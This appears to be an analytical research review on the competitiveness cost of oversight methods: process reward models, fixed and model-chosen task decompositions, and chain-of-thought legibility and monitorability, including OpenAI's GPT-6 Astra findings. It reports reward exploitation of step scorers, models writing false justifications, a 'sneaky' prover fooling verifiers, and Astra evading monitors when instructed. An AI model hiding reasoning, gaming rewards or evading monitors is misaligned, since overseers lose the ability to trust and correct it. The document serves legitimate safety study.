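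Their method uses step scores only for problems where every attempt fails, and otherwise relies on the program that checks answers. It raised average accuracy on six tests by about 20% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with baselines that included outcome-only training. When they trained on step scores alone, the scores rose while the number of correct answers stayed flat, the exploitation DeepSeek had described. The scores were also least reliable on the hardest problems, where many correct solutions received low scores.

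Agrawal and colleagues list the same step scorers for both model sizes, so the larger model had a relatively weaker scorer. This may be why it gained less, rather than step scores losing value with scale. A developer who scaled up the scorer along with the model might see no decline.

Step-by-step supervision may also be possible without learned judges. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that process reward models make rewards opaque and exploitable again, after checking outcomes with programs had removed those problems. It proposes using programs to check each step as well. *LeanPRM* (2026) bases its step judgements on Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. Checks like these are hard to fool, but they only work where someone can formally state what a valid step is.

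### Whose judgement the step scores carry

Many recent process reward models use little or no human judgement of steps. Math-Shepherd, one of the scorers in VeriGate, estimates a step's quality by having a model continue from it several times and counting how many continuations reach the correct answer. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* gives this approach some theoretical support by proving that an optimal step reward can come from how much a step improves a policy's expected result over its usual choice.

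| Source of the judgement | Examples | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| People | Lightman and colleagues' labels | A person found the step correct |
| A model imitating people | Lightman and colleagues' large reward model; the first DeepSeekMath-V2 verifiers, for whole proofs | A person would probably approve |
| A signal learned from outcomes | Math-Shepherd; Fan and colleagues' judge | The judgement helps to reach or predict a correct result |

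Math-Shepherd's method would give a score of 0.95 to a step from which a model reaches the right answer 95 times out of 100, even if no mathematician could follow the step. A human labeller would reject that step, and so would a model that imitated her well. A signal of this kind doesn't restrict the system to steps that people can judge, so it avoids the competitiveness penalty, but it also doesn't provide the oversight that people accept the penalty to get. It can even reward a step for manipulative effects later on, which myopic training is meant to prevent.

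Oversight is clearly human-structured only when the judgements come from people or from a model imitating people. Fan and colleagues' judge is harder to classify because its marks come with written explanations that a person can read and dispute, but its training rewards only the verdict on the final answer.

### What this implies for the trend

None of these experiments measured a compute multiplier at two scales, and only two varied scale at all. In the one from 2023, the advantage of step scores grew with the number of candidate solutions, but in VeriGate it was smaller for the larger model. Amplification proposes scaling the judge along with the model, which neither experiment did.

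Whether a program can check the answer has so far mattered more than scale. When it can, most developers now do without human step labels, which initially had an advantage over weak competitors. DeepSeek went back to judging the reasoning for tasks such as proofs, where a program can't check the answer. If AI systems move on to longer tasks with results that are harder to measure, the average penalty could fall even if it stays the same for each kind of task.

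The share of supervision done by humans may also shrink. Lightman and colleagues used about 800,000 human step labels, while DeepSeekMath-V2 used no human labels in its last two rounds. If automatic labels keep matching expert judgement, human labelling becomes a one-off task, the additive overhead that Christiano hoped for. If they drift, the system will still look competitive, but its overseers will be approving proofs by a standard that people no longer set.

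## Whether fixed task decompositions lose their value as models improve

A step reward scores a solution that one model wrote from start to finish, whereas iterated amplification divides the work, so that each copy of the model answers one piece without seeing the rest. Dividing the work helps if a model is more reliable on a small piece than on the whole task, and hurts if information is lost between the pieces. Both effects change as models improve, so a split that helps a weaker model can hurt a stronger one.

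### Summarising a book from its pieces

The closest large test of amplification is *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), in which Wu, Ouyang and colleagues set out to train GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A person normally has to read a novel before judging a summary of it, and Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting training data this way would cost over 50 times as much per example as their method.

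The method builds a tree of summaries. A fixed program cuts the book into short passages, and the model summarises each one. The program then joins neighbouring summaries and the model summarises the result, repeating until one summary covers the whole book. People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries at different levels of the tree, but they only had to consider the text that went into each summary. A reader who doubts a claim in the final summary can often trace it down the tree to the original passage. The scheme is simpler than full amplification because the program always divides the text the same way, so neither a person nor the model has to choose the subtasks.

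Two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated summaries of them from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for more than 15%, scores that some human summaries also received. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. The model's summaries often read like lists of events, and they scored lower than its summaries of individual pieces because mistakes accumulated at higher levels of the tree.

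Some of the mistakes came from splitting books into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that this means a dance. The model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried about themes that build up slowly, such as a growing resentment, because each detail may be too minor to be included in any chapter summary.

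In 2021 this split had no practical alternative, because GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, and the training books averaged over 100,000 words. By 2025 GPT-5 could take in 272,000 tokens, enough for most novels, so a developer can now give the model the whole book. However, *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) found that GPT-5's answers got significantly worse as inputs grew, even when the inputs were within the model's limit.

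Wu and colleagues didn't distil the tree into a single model that reads a book and writes its summary. They noted that this wouldn't have saved much computation in the finished system, which used most of it to summarise the lowest-level passages. Christiano's argument that distillation removes the extra computation needed to run a decomposition is therefore weaker for tasks where the model has to read everything anyway.

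### Answering subquestions in isolation

The book experiment couldn't measure how much the split hurt performance, because there was no undivided system to compare it with. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) could make that comparison because its 1,200 multiple-choice questions were short. One question was whether the bands The Shins and Paramore formed in that order. The model can reason about this freely, or it can first ask when each band formed. If it asks subquestions, it can answer them all in one context, where it still sees the original question, or answer each in a fresh context that contains only the subquestion.

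The researchers measured accuracy and two signs of whether the written reasoning reflected how the model reached its answer. They inserted a mistake into the reasoning and counted how often the answer changed, since a mistake should often change the answer if the model relies on its reasoning. They also had the user suggest a wrong answer and measured how far accuracy fell. The model never mentioned the suggestion in its reasoning, so a fall in accuracy showed an influence that the reasoning left out.

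| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after a mistake | Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Writing subquestions barely reduced accuracy, but isolating them reduced it by nearly four more points. Together, the two steps raised the error rate from 14.0% with free reasoning to 18.2%, a 30% increase. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original question, failed to get an answer, and asked it again. However, isolation also made the final answer depend more on the reasoning that an overseer could read.

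The experiment used a single model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, so it can't show a trend. Radhakrishnan and colleagues were unsure how further training, especially in answering questions by decomposition, would affect the trade-off. The short questions also favoured free reasoning, because a model with only a few sentences to keep track of gains little from a fresh context, and isolation mainly withholds information from it.

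### Comparisons across models

If splitting a task makes up for a model's weaknesses, stronger models should gain less from it. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on multi-agent systems, in which several copies of a model share a task. MetaGPT, for example, writes software with copies in roles such as product manager, architect and tester. The paper repeated the experiments behind three published ChatGPT results, using Gemini 2.0 Flash. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

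| System and test | ChatGPT, one agent → several | Gemini 2.0 Flash, one agent → several | Errors removed, ChatGPT | Errors removed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, programming | 67.0% → 87.7% | 90.2% → 93.2% | 63% | 31% |
| Self-collaboration, programming | 52.2% → 68.2% | 79.6% → 80.8% | 33% | 6% |
| Debate, grade-school mathematics | 77% → 85% | 93.8% → 94.6% | 35% | 13% |

The gain in percentage points had to shrink because a system that already scores above 90% has little room to improve, but the share of errors removed fell as well. Across nine tests, the multi-agent systems also generated between 2 and 22 times as many tokens as a single agent. In grade-school mathematics, Gemini wrote about 13 times as much text to remove roughly one error in eight.

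These results suggest that a fixed split can go from a clear advantage to a poor use of computation within a few model generations. The exception was AIME, the hardest mathematics test in the study, where the multi-agent system consistently did better. The results are less conclusive about decomposition, because the agents in a debate all work on the same problem and criticise one another's answers, which repeats the work more than it divides it.

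Gao and colleagues also found cases where passing work between agents caused errors. In one, a solver had worked out that the answer was 55. The agent that summarised the round reported only that the solvers disagreed, and in the next round the solver switched to 28.

*WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models on the harder task of writing a program along with a machine-checked proof that it works. In one setup, a single agent edits the whole file, reads the error messages and tries again. The other setup extracts each statement that still needs a proof, gives it to a separate agent and assembles the results.

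| Model | One agent | Separate agents for each subgoal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% | +2.1 points |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63.3% | 51.9% | −11.4 points |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% | −6.9 points |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.1% | 66.7% | −7.4 points |

The split system did worse than the single agent with three of the four models, even though it was allowed 1,024 turns per problem and the single agent only 512. The one model that gained was also the weakest on its own, which fits the idea that stronger models need splitting less. But the other three don't fit it, since splitting hurt Sonnet more than it hurt Opus, the stronger model. The four models also come from three companies that train them differently, which may matter more than their general ability. Gloeckle and colleagues saw anecdotal signs that the split system kept improving on long sorting programs over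 hundreds of calls, and they found its progress easier to interpret.

Splitting can also help with one part of a job and hurt another. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs*, divided the generation of design files for an underwater vehicle into fixed stages. At each stage they used either a single model call or a group of agents that drafted, checked and corrected the file. For one type of file, the group raised the share with valid syntax from 50% to 100% for DeepSeek-V4 and from 0% to 80% for Qwen3-max. Claude Sonnet 4.6 already produced valid files every time, and the group made it worse at identifying the right elements for the design. Checking and repair probably account for much of the benefit, since the single-call version followed the same stages.

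The broadest comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which covers 260 configurations of single-agent and multi-agent systems across six benchmarks and three model families. Stronger models did better under every arrangement, and coordination that didn't suit the task lowered performance. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, describe the results as gains on some kinds of task and losses of up to 70% on sequential planning. They add that the study's formula for predicting when extra agents help has a cross-validated R² of 0.37, so it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

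### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for fixed task decompositions. The researchers used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and the researchers required every move to be correct.

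Even a small error rate per step makes failure likely when a task has many steps. If a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, it completes n steps correctly with probability (1 − ε)^n.

| Errors per step | Success over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Over 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | Practically zero |
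| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 35% |

To have a 90% chance of finishing, the model could make only about one error in ten million steps. The reasoning models in an earlier study reliably solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves, but failed almost completely with more disks.

Splitting the puzzle into single moves doesn't solve this by itself, since a million separate calls offer a million chances to fail. But it makes voting practical. Meyerson and colleagues repeated the call for each move until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a call is right with probability p and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the correct one wins with probability

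1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If each call is right 99% of the time (p = 0.99) and an answer must lead by four votes to win (k = 4), the vote picks a wrong answer about once in 96 million steps. The chance of completing the whole puzzle is then 99%, at about four calls per move. Each additional vote of lead makes a wrong result about 99 times rarer, so a lead of five gives the same chance of completing a task 99 times as long.

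Voting wouldn't work on large pieces. At the same 1% error rate per move, the model would get a 1,000-move piece right only about once in 23,000 attempts, and voting would need several correct attempts. Voting also fails if every call makes the same mistake. To reduce this risk, Meyerson and colleagues discarded badly formatted or otherwise suspicious answers, which they took as a sign that the model was confused.

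The system completed the million-step puzzle without an error, and relatively small models without special reasoning training were enough. This is a serious objection to the idea that splitting tasks only makes up for weak models. A better model can finish a longer task in one attempt, but as long as it makes any errors, some tasks will be too long for it, and splitting and voting can still do better on those.

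However, the puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers knew in advance what counted as a step, and they describe finding good decompositions automatically as an open question. The positions of 20 disks fit in a short message, so each call can include all the necessary information, whereas a novel can't be summarized that completely. Because there are few possible moves, a program can count votes by looking for identical answers, which it couldn't do with paragraphs of legal advice.

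The comparison also leaves out the best unrestricted method, which is to have a model write a program that solves the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this option, but they wanted to study long chains of model calls. A developer who only wanted the solution would ask for the program. That might take a single call, compared with more than four million for the voting system in the example above, so the compute multiplier would be in the millions.

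### Context loss against handover cost

Anchan and Sen propose a mathematical model to explain these conflicting results. An agent that does a whole task carries a growing record of its earlier work, which makes its later steps less reliable. A fresh agent avoids this but depends on whatever note the previous agent left.

In a simplified version, a task has L steps and succeeds only if every step does. The chances of success multiply, so it is easier to add up their negative logarithms, which for small risks are roughly the chances of failure. Suppose each earlier step in the agent's context adds a to its loss on the current step. At step t it carries t − 1 earlier steps, so over the whole task the extra loss is

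a × (0 + 1 + ... + (L − 1)) = aL(L − 1)/2.

A chain of fresh agents, one per step, avoids this loss but pays h at each of its L − 1 handovers. Splitting wins when

aL(L − 1)/2 > h(L − 1), which means L > 2h/a.

Anchan and Sen illustrate this with invented but plausible figures for an agent checking a ledger. With a = 0.002 and h = 0.0215, including the small burden of reading the note, splitting is better for 22 or more transactions.

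As models improve, the direction in which the crossover moves depends on whether a or h falls faster. If a halves while h stays the same, a single agent remains the better choice for ledgers about twice as long. If h halves instead, splitting becomes the better choice at about half the length. If both halve, the crossover stays where it was, but the logarithmic gap between the two systems also halves, so they perform more alike at every length. If long contexts do no harm, a is zero and every handover that loses information makes the system worse. Several published proofs that a single agent always does at least as well assume that long contexts do no harm.

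Anchan and Sen predict that each improvement in handling long contexts will widen the range of tasks on which a single agent performs best. This is true if the loss at each handover stays the same, but better models may also write better notes. For some tasks, the loss can already be close to zero. A million-step task needs a loss of about one in a million or less at each handover, which the Towers of Hanoi system could achieve because it passed on the position of every disk.

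In this model, a split made for oversight could also become a greater disadvantage as AI systems improve. In the ledger example, the chance of success is highest when agents change every four or five transactions. Suppose a developer changes agents after every transaction so that a person can check each one. On a 100-transaction ledger, the chance of success is about 5%, compared with 16% for agents that each handle five. If better long-context ability halves all the losses from context length, these figures become 7% and 30%. Both systems improve, but the five-transaction split goes from 3.3 to 4.1 times as likely to succeed as the one-transaction split. The developer can avoid this penalty by letting one agent continue while a person checks its work after each transaction, since the check doesn't require erasing the agent's memory of earlier transactions.

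Anchan and Sen tested the model by giving ledgers to gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight language model. Some transactions reversed earlier ones and identified them only by number, so an agent needed either the history or a good note to process them. The split system changed agents every five transactions.

| Transactions | Correct final balance, one agent | Correct final balance, split |
|---|---|---|
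| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

They had measured the effects of context length and of a handover in separate runs. From these they predicted that splitting would do better at all three lengths, and their predicted success rates on a related measure were within nine percentage points of the results. At 100 transactions, the split system was more accurate and probably cheaper. Both systems generated about the same number of tokens, but the single agent processed 2 million input tokens per ledger, compared with 200,000 for the split system.

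This is promising but limited evidence for the model. The predicted crossover was at 10 transactions, so no test used a ledger short enough for the single agent to do better. The estimated loss from handovers was too uncertain to rule out zero. The experiment also used only one language model, so it can't show whether a or h falls faster as language models improve.

The effect of context length also depends on what counts as a failure. In a separate experiment with the same language model, adding about 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text barely affected its arithmetic but raised the share of responses that left out the required answer line from zero to 25.5%.

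### When stronger models gain more

One set of results appears to contradict the trend that Gao and colleagues found. Anchan and Sen report an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues that tested a calculation involving many investors, whose transactions were scattered through long tables of prices. An expert divided the task among separate agents for each investor. This raised GPT-4o's score from 22.1 to 22.6, GPT-OSS-120B's from 26.1 to 36.1, and GPT-5's from 57.0 to 96.5. GPT-5, the strongest model, gained the most, for about 16% more than the cost of the undivided baseline. Automatically designed multi-agent systems gained at most 6.6 points and cost roughly two to five times as much.

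Both findings can be right if splitting a task helps models of intermediate ability most. In an invented example, a task has 20 steps, and the model is five times as likely to fail at a step when it handles the whole task at once.

| Failure rate on an isolated step | Success when split | Success when whole | Gain from splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 0% | 1 point |
| 2% | 67% | 12% | 55 points |
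| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 8 points |

The weakest model can't do the individual pieces, so splitting the task hardly helps. The middle model can do the pieces but not the whole task, so splitting helps. The strongest model can nearly always do the pieces and the whole, and splitting would make its results slightly worse if each handover also failed 0.5% of the time. GPT-4o was probably near the top of this table on the investor task and GPT-5 near the middle, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was near the bottom on grade-school mathematics.

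On this account, any particular split eventually loses its value on a fixed task. Splitting in general may keep its value, because developers give better models harder tasks, and a model that no longer needs a split on one task may still benefit from one on the next. But each new task needs a good split, and in the audit the expert's design succeeded where the automatic ones mostly failed. The human work of designing splits could therefore become a growing part of the penalty.

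### Splits that the model chooses

A model that designs its own splits would avoid that expense. Zhang and colleagues describe a system, called a recursive language model, that stores a long input as a variable in a programming environment instead of having the model read it directly. The model writes code to look at parts of the input, divide it up and call a language model on the pieces. It decides for itself where to cut and how many calls to make.

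They compared this with giving GPT-5 the whole input and with a fixed procedure that summarises the material whenever the context fills up. Some inputs in the code and document tests were too long for GPT-5, which is why it scored zero on the documents.

| Test | Input length in tokens | Whole input | Fixed summarising | Model's own splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a code library | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
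| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 70.5 | 91.3 |
| Classifying and counting entries | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 |
| Finding matching pairs of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 58.0 |

The last two inputs fitted comfortably within GPT-5's limit, so the benefit didn't come only from handling inputs that were too long for it. The pairs test requires the model to consider nearly every combination of entries, which is easy with a program loop but hard in one reading. On that test the recursive system cost about twice as much per question as GPT-5 alone. The comparison with fixed summarising slightly favours the recursive system, because GPT-5-nano, a cheaper model, wrote the summaries, while the stronger GPT-5-mini answered the recursive calls.

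Splitting a task well takes skill. Qwen3-8B, a small model, struggled to use the system until Zhang and colleagues trained it on 1,000 examples from unrelated tasks, which improved its results by a median of 28%. Even the much larger Qwen3-Coder scored lower on the code questions when it could call a model on pieces of the input (56%) than when it could only write code to inspect them (66%).

A fixed split doesn't adapt as models improve, so it can begin to limit their performance, as Sutton would predict. A model that chooses how to split a task can use larger pieces as its memory for long contexts improves, or stop splitting altogether. Its performance penalty should therefore be smaller than with a fixed split, provided that it judges well when to divide a task.

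This flexibility helps oversight only if a person can still judge the subtasks. Ought's definition of a process-based system lets the model choose its subtasks on that condition, but nothing in the recursive system enforces it. A program that compares every pair among 1,000 entries makes 499,500 comparisons, so a reviewer could read the program and check a sample of the comparisons, but not read them all. If developers train the model only on final results, it may learn to divide tasks in ways that raise its score but make no sense to a reviewer.

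### Accuracy without oversight

Most of these comparisons measure only how well a system performs and sometimes what it costs. Only Wu and colleagues had people oversee the pieces, by judging individual summaries during training. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did measure whether the written reasoning influenced the answer. The others can show whether splitting makes a system more capable, but the competitiveness penalty also includes the overseer's time and any good steps she rejects because she can't follow them.

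Splitting a task can make a system more accurate without making it any easier to oversee, because pieces that are the right size for a model may be the wrong size for a person. Anyone can check a single move in the Towers of Hanoi, but checking all 1,048,575 moves at five seconds each would take about 1,450 hours. In a task without such simple rules, each piece might also look correct by itself while a reviewer misses a mistake in how the pieces fit together.

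In Radhakrishnan and colleagues' study, answering subquestions in isolation lowered the model's accuracy by 4.2 points but also cut the damage from a user's wrong suggestion by more than half. A benchmark that measured only accuracy under normal conditions would have shown only the drop in accuracy.

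## Whether human-like reasoning survives outcome training

The argument that the penalty shrinks depends on models still writing reasoning that people can follow after outcome training. If they don't, the developer has to constrain them to keep their reasoning readable, which makes them less competitive.

"Human-like reasoning" can mean text that is readable, that reflects the computation behind the answer, or that divides the task roughly as a person would. Ideally, an overseer wants all three. Suppose a model reviewing the iron studies rejects one because the user hoped for a different conclusion, but writes "high risk of bias" as its reason. This trace is readable but doesn't reflect the computation. Or the model might truthfully write that the study's figures have a rounding pattern that tends to go with unreliable results. A reviewer could understand that reason, but she would never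 have made it a step in the review and might not be able to judge it.

### Why traces start out readable

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text that people wrote, including proofs, worked solutions and arguments, so its first attempts at written reasoning resemble theirs. The architecture also favours written reasoning. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before it writes the next one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) explains that on a difficult task the model therefore has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The paper calls this lucky and lists drift away from legible English as one of the threats to it.

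Outcome rewards depend only on the result. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that if training never rewards or penalizes the reasoning trace, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. OpenAI has tried to train this way since its first reasoning models. But this approach also gives the model no incentive to keep its trace readable. It conflicts with process supervision, which might teach a model to write acceptable steps while reasoning differently.

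Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, put the problem mathematically. They treat a model as producing pairs of a trace z and an answer y. P(z, y) is the probability that people would produce a pair in response to a given prompt, and π(z, y) is the probability that the model would. The model's language drift is the average over prompts of

Σ P(z, y) × ln(P(z, y) / π(z, y)).

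Drift is the distance between a model's reasoning trace and human language. Sullivan and Koller prove that outcome training allows unlimited drift, because the trace can change in any way without lowering the reward. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of examples limits drift, because the examples are a fixed distance from human language.

They also prove that for any cap on drift, a looser cap allows a higher reward. They suggest this means developers can't improve monitorability at the frontier without harming performance. An invented example shows why this doesn't follow from the proof alone.

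Suppose people solve a problem correctly 60% of the time, and a model almost always writes one of the traces that lead people to the right answer. The model's drift is 1.2 if it is right 99% of the time and 3.0 if it is right 99.99% of the time. Drift grows without limit as its errors disappear, even though a person could have written nearly every trace. A model that writes like a person half the time and produces gibberish the other half has a drift of only ln 2, about 0.7. Capping drift is therefore different from keeping traces readable. Sullivan and Koller also acknowledge that their proof doesn't show how much a practical limit would reduce reward.

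### Traces people can't read

Their experiments suggest that outcome training causes more drift than imitation does on new kinds of task, where the base model can't already produce the required reasoning. Developers need to train on such tasks to advance the state of the art. Separate training runs that began with the same model and data also developed different language habits, so even a model trained on the same tasks might be unable to read another's trace.

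Some drift changes what words mean. In one trace, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on outcomes confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. Larger models sometimes write passages with no apparent meaning. Sullivan and Koller quote part of a GPT-5 trace, found during an evaluation by the research organisation METR, that includes the line "Ear illusions."

They also cite an experiment in which removing illegible passages from the traces of frontier models considerably lowered performance, which suggests that the passages were of some use. A developer who forbids such passages would lose that benefit unless the model can express the same content in ordinary language, which would probably take more words.

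### What readability has cost so far

*DeepSeek-R1* measured one such loss in performance by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without R1's language-consistency reward, which encourages the model to keep to one language. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training continued. With it, the model's language stayed consistent, its mathematics scores were about the same, and its coding scores were slightly lower.

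This penalty is small, but keeping a trace in one language gives an overseer only a small part of what they need. Bilingual people also switch between languages, and an overseer can translate a mixed trace. Even a trace entirely in English can be impossible to follow. The experiment used only one model size, so it can't show whether the penalty changes with scale.

*Think Natively* (2025) found a similar trade-off when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to respond in the language of the question. Removing the language reward raised accuracy, but the model then answered every question in English. An overseer who reads English could use the more accurate model, so whether this counts as a penalty for oversight depends on which languages the overseer reads.

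An earlier method aimed for solutions that are easy to check, which is closer to what an overseer needs. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained small verifiers to predict whether a solution was correct. They also trained a "helpful" model to write correct solutions that the verifiers accepted, and a "sneaky" one to write incorrect solutions that fooled them. During training, the helpful model became more accurate and the verifiers became harder to fool. People checking solutions under time pressure also got better at judging the helpful model's work, but worse at judging the sneaky model's.

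Requiring checkable solutions may have limited the helpful model's accuracy even as it rose, since an equally large model trained only for correctness with the same amount of computation might have done better. This legibility penalty arises whenever the solution that is easiest to check isn't the one the model is most likely to get right.

### Readable traces that mislead

A fluent reasoning trace can leave out what determined the answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a news report, describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave models hints about test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

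These percentages may make traces look less faithful than they are. Exame also reports that Zaman and Srivastava showed a hint can influence the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test were classified as faithful by other measures.

A misleading trace can be worse for an overseer than no trace. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, monitored records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it was given only the actions, and 51% when it was also given the full trace. OpenAI didn't explain the difference or report how many records the comparison included, so the figures are hard to generalise from.

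### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a set of tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. The tests ask three kinds of question:

- Researchers change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer.
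- The task has only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that requires certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- The result has a property that researchers can check, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

The score is the share of positive cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases that it clears. This is the square of the two shares' geometric mean. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating programs and clears 90% of honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags every program scores zero, because it clears none of the honest ones.

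OpenAI compared monitors given only the trace, only the actions and final output, or everything. As in Guan and colleagues' original work, longer traces were generally easier to monitor, and monitors with access to the trace did much better than those without it.

This suggests that a developer could make a model easier to monitor by having it reason for longer. Suppose customers would choose a setting that uses 1,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, but the overseer needs 3,000. The developer then generates three times as much reasoning, although better answers may make up for part of the extra compute. The ratio stays at 3 only if the two lengths change in proportion. It rises if better models need less and less text to reach an answer while overseers need as much as before.

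### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its reasoning traces were harder to monitor than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths, though the gap narrowed for longer traces. OpenAI attributes most of the overall difference to Astra's shorter traces, which often left out the evidence a monitor needed and were sometimes nearly empty. Astra's actions, however, were easier to monitor than Sol's.

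The gap remained on two tests even when the traces were long. One of these tests added a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in Astra's traces seemed independent of the opinion, so longer traces didn't help.

AISI found Astra's raw reasoning generally understandable, but more compressed than that of earlier models and with more phrases whose meaning was unclear. It also had preliminary evidence that traces became less legible later in long tasks. Other tests measured how well the models could control their traces and how much they could do without writing any reasoning:

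| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about how to write the trace (OpenAI, traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed instructions about how to write the trace (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon on mathematics problems without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

A model's time horizon is the length of problem, measured in human working time, that it solves half the time. AISI warned that Astra's figure may be too high if the problems had appeared in its training data. Control over the trace matters because a model that can write its trace as instructed could also make it less informative. In March 2026, OpenAI had published a reassuring post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, but Astra overturned that reassurance within six months. OpenAI also reports that Astra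 could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blog review from November 2026, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at this in some tests.

### Whether the decline comes from scale

OpenAI found that control rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models, and that control was correlated with the ability to solve problems without written reasoning. It was fairly confident that it had put no significant direct pressure on Astra's traces, and quite confident that changes in architecture hadn't caused the increase. Pachocki adds that keeping the trace free of supervision has become harder because models now mix reasoning with tool use and communication, much of which developers have to supervise.

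OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) later used the same two abilities as proxies for monitorability. Base models that predicted text better were better at reasoning without a trace, as were models with some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over the trace. OpenAI calls the proxies imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they scale.

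If so, pretraining has two opposite effects. Human text teaches a model to write reasoning that people recognise, but better pretraining also lets the model answer without writing that reasoning out. Suppose a task that once took 2,000 tokens of reasoning now needs only a 200-token answer. Requiring the old trace would make the model generate about ten times as much text. The trace might also be less informative, since a model that can reach the answer without the steps may not have used the steps it writes down.

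Harder tasks still require written reasoning. OpenAI found mathematics problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. If developers keep giving better models harder work, much of that work may still produce useful written reasoning, even as the reasoning for any particular task gets shorter. This is less reassuring if a model can do serious harm with a task that has become easy for it.

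Scale may explain only part of the decline. The blog post *Astra is hard to monitor* estimates that Astra's general capabilities alone would have put its time horizon without written reasoning at five to nine minutes, well below 30.9. It suggests that changes in architecture or accidental pressure on the traces may account for the rest. The post notes that this would be better news, because a developer can reverse a training mistake more easily than it can give up capability. However, the estimate is informal, and possible contamination of the mathematics problems could explain some of the difference.

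Developers may also be able to train monitorability back in. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning traces for being informative about the model's own output. This stage uses no labels and no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to tailor its traces to one. Monitorability improved in all three models tested whose traces had become less monitorable through compression, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents. The training also helped monitors predict unsafe responses in models whose traces had not been degraded.

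This is evidence that a decline isn't inevitable, but it doesn't establish that the method would keep up with a model like Astra. Reasoning can also be informative about the output without being readable, since a private code could carry the same information.

### What the tests leave out

| Property of the trace | Relevant evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A person can read it | DeepSeek's language reward, Sullivan and Koller's experiments, AISI's review of Astra | Usually true, but outcome training can weaken it |
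| It reflects the computation | Hint experiments, OpenAI's monitorability tests | Only partly true, and less so for Astra than for Sol |
| Its steps match a division of the task that a person would choose | No direct test | Unknown |

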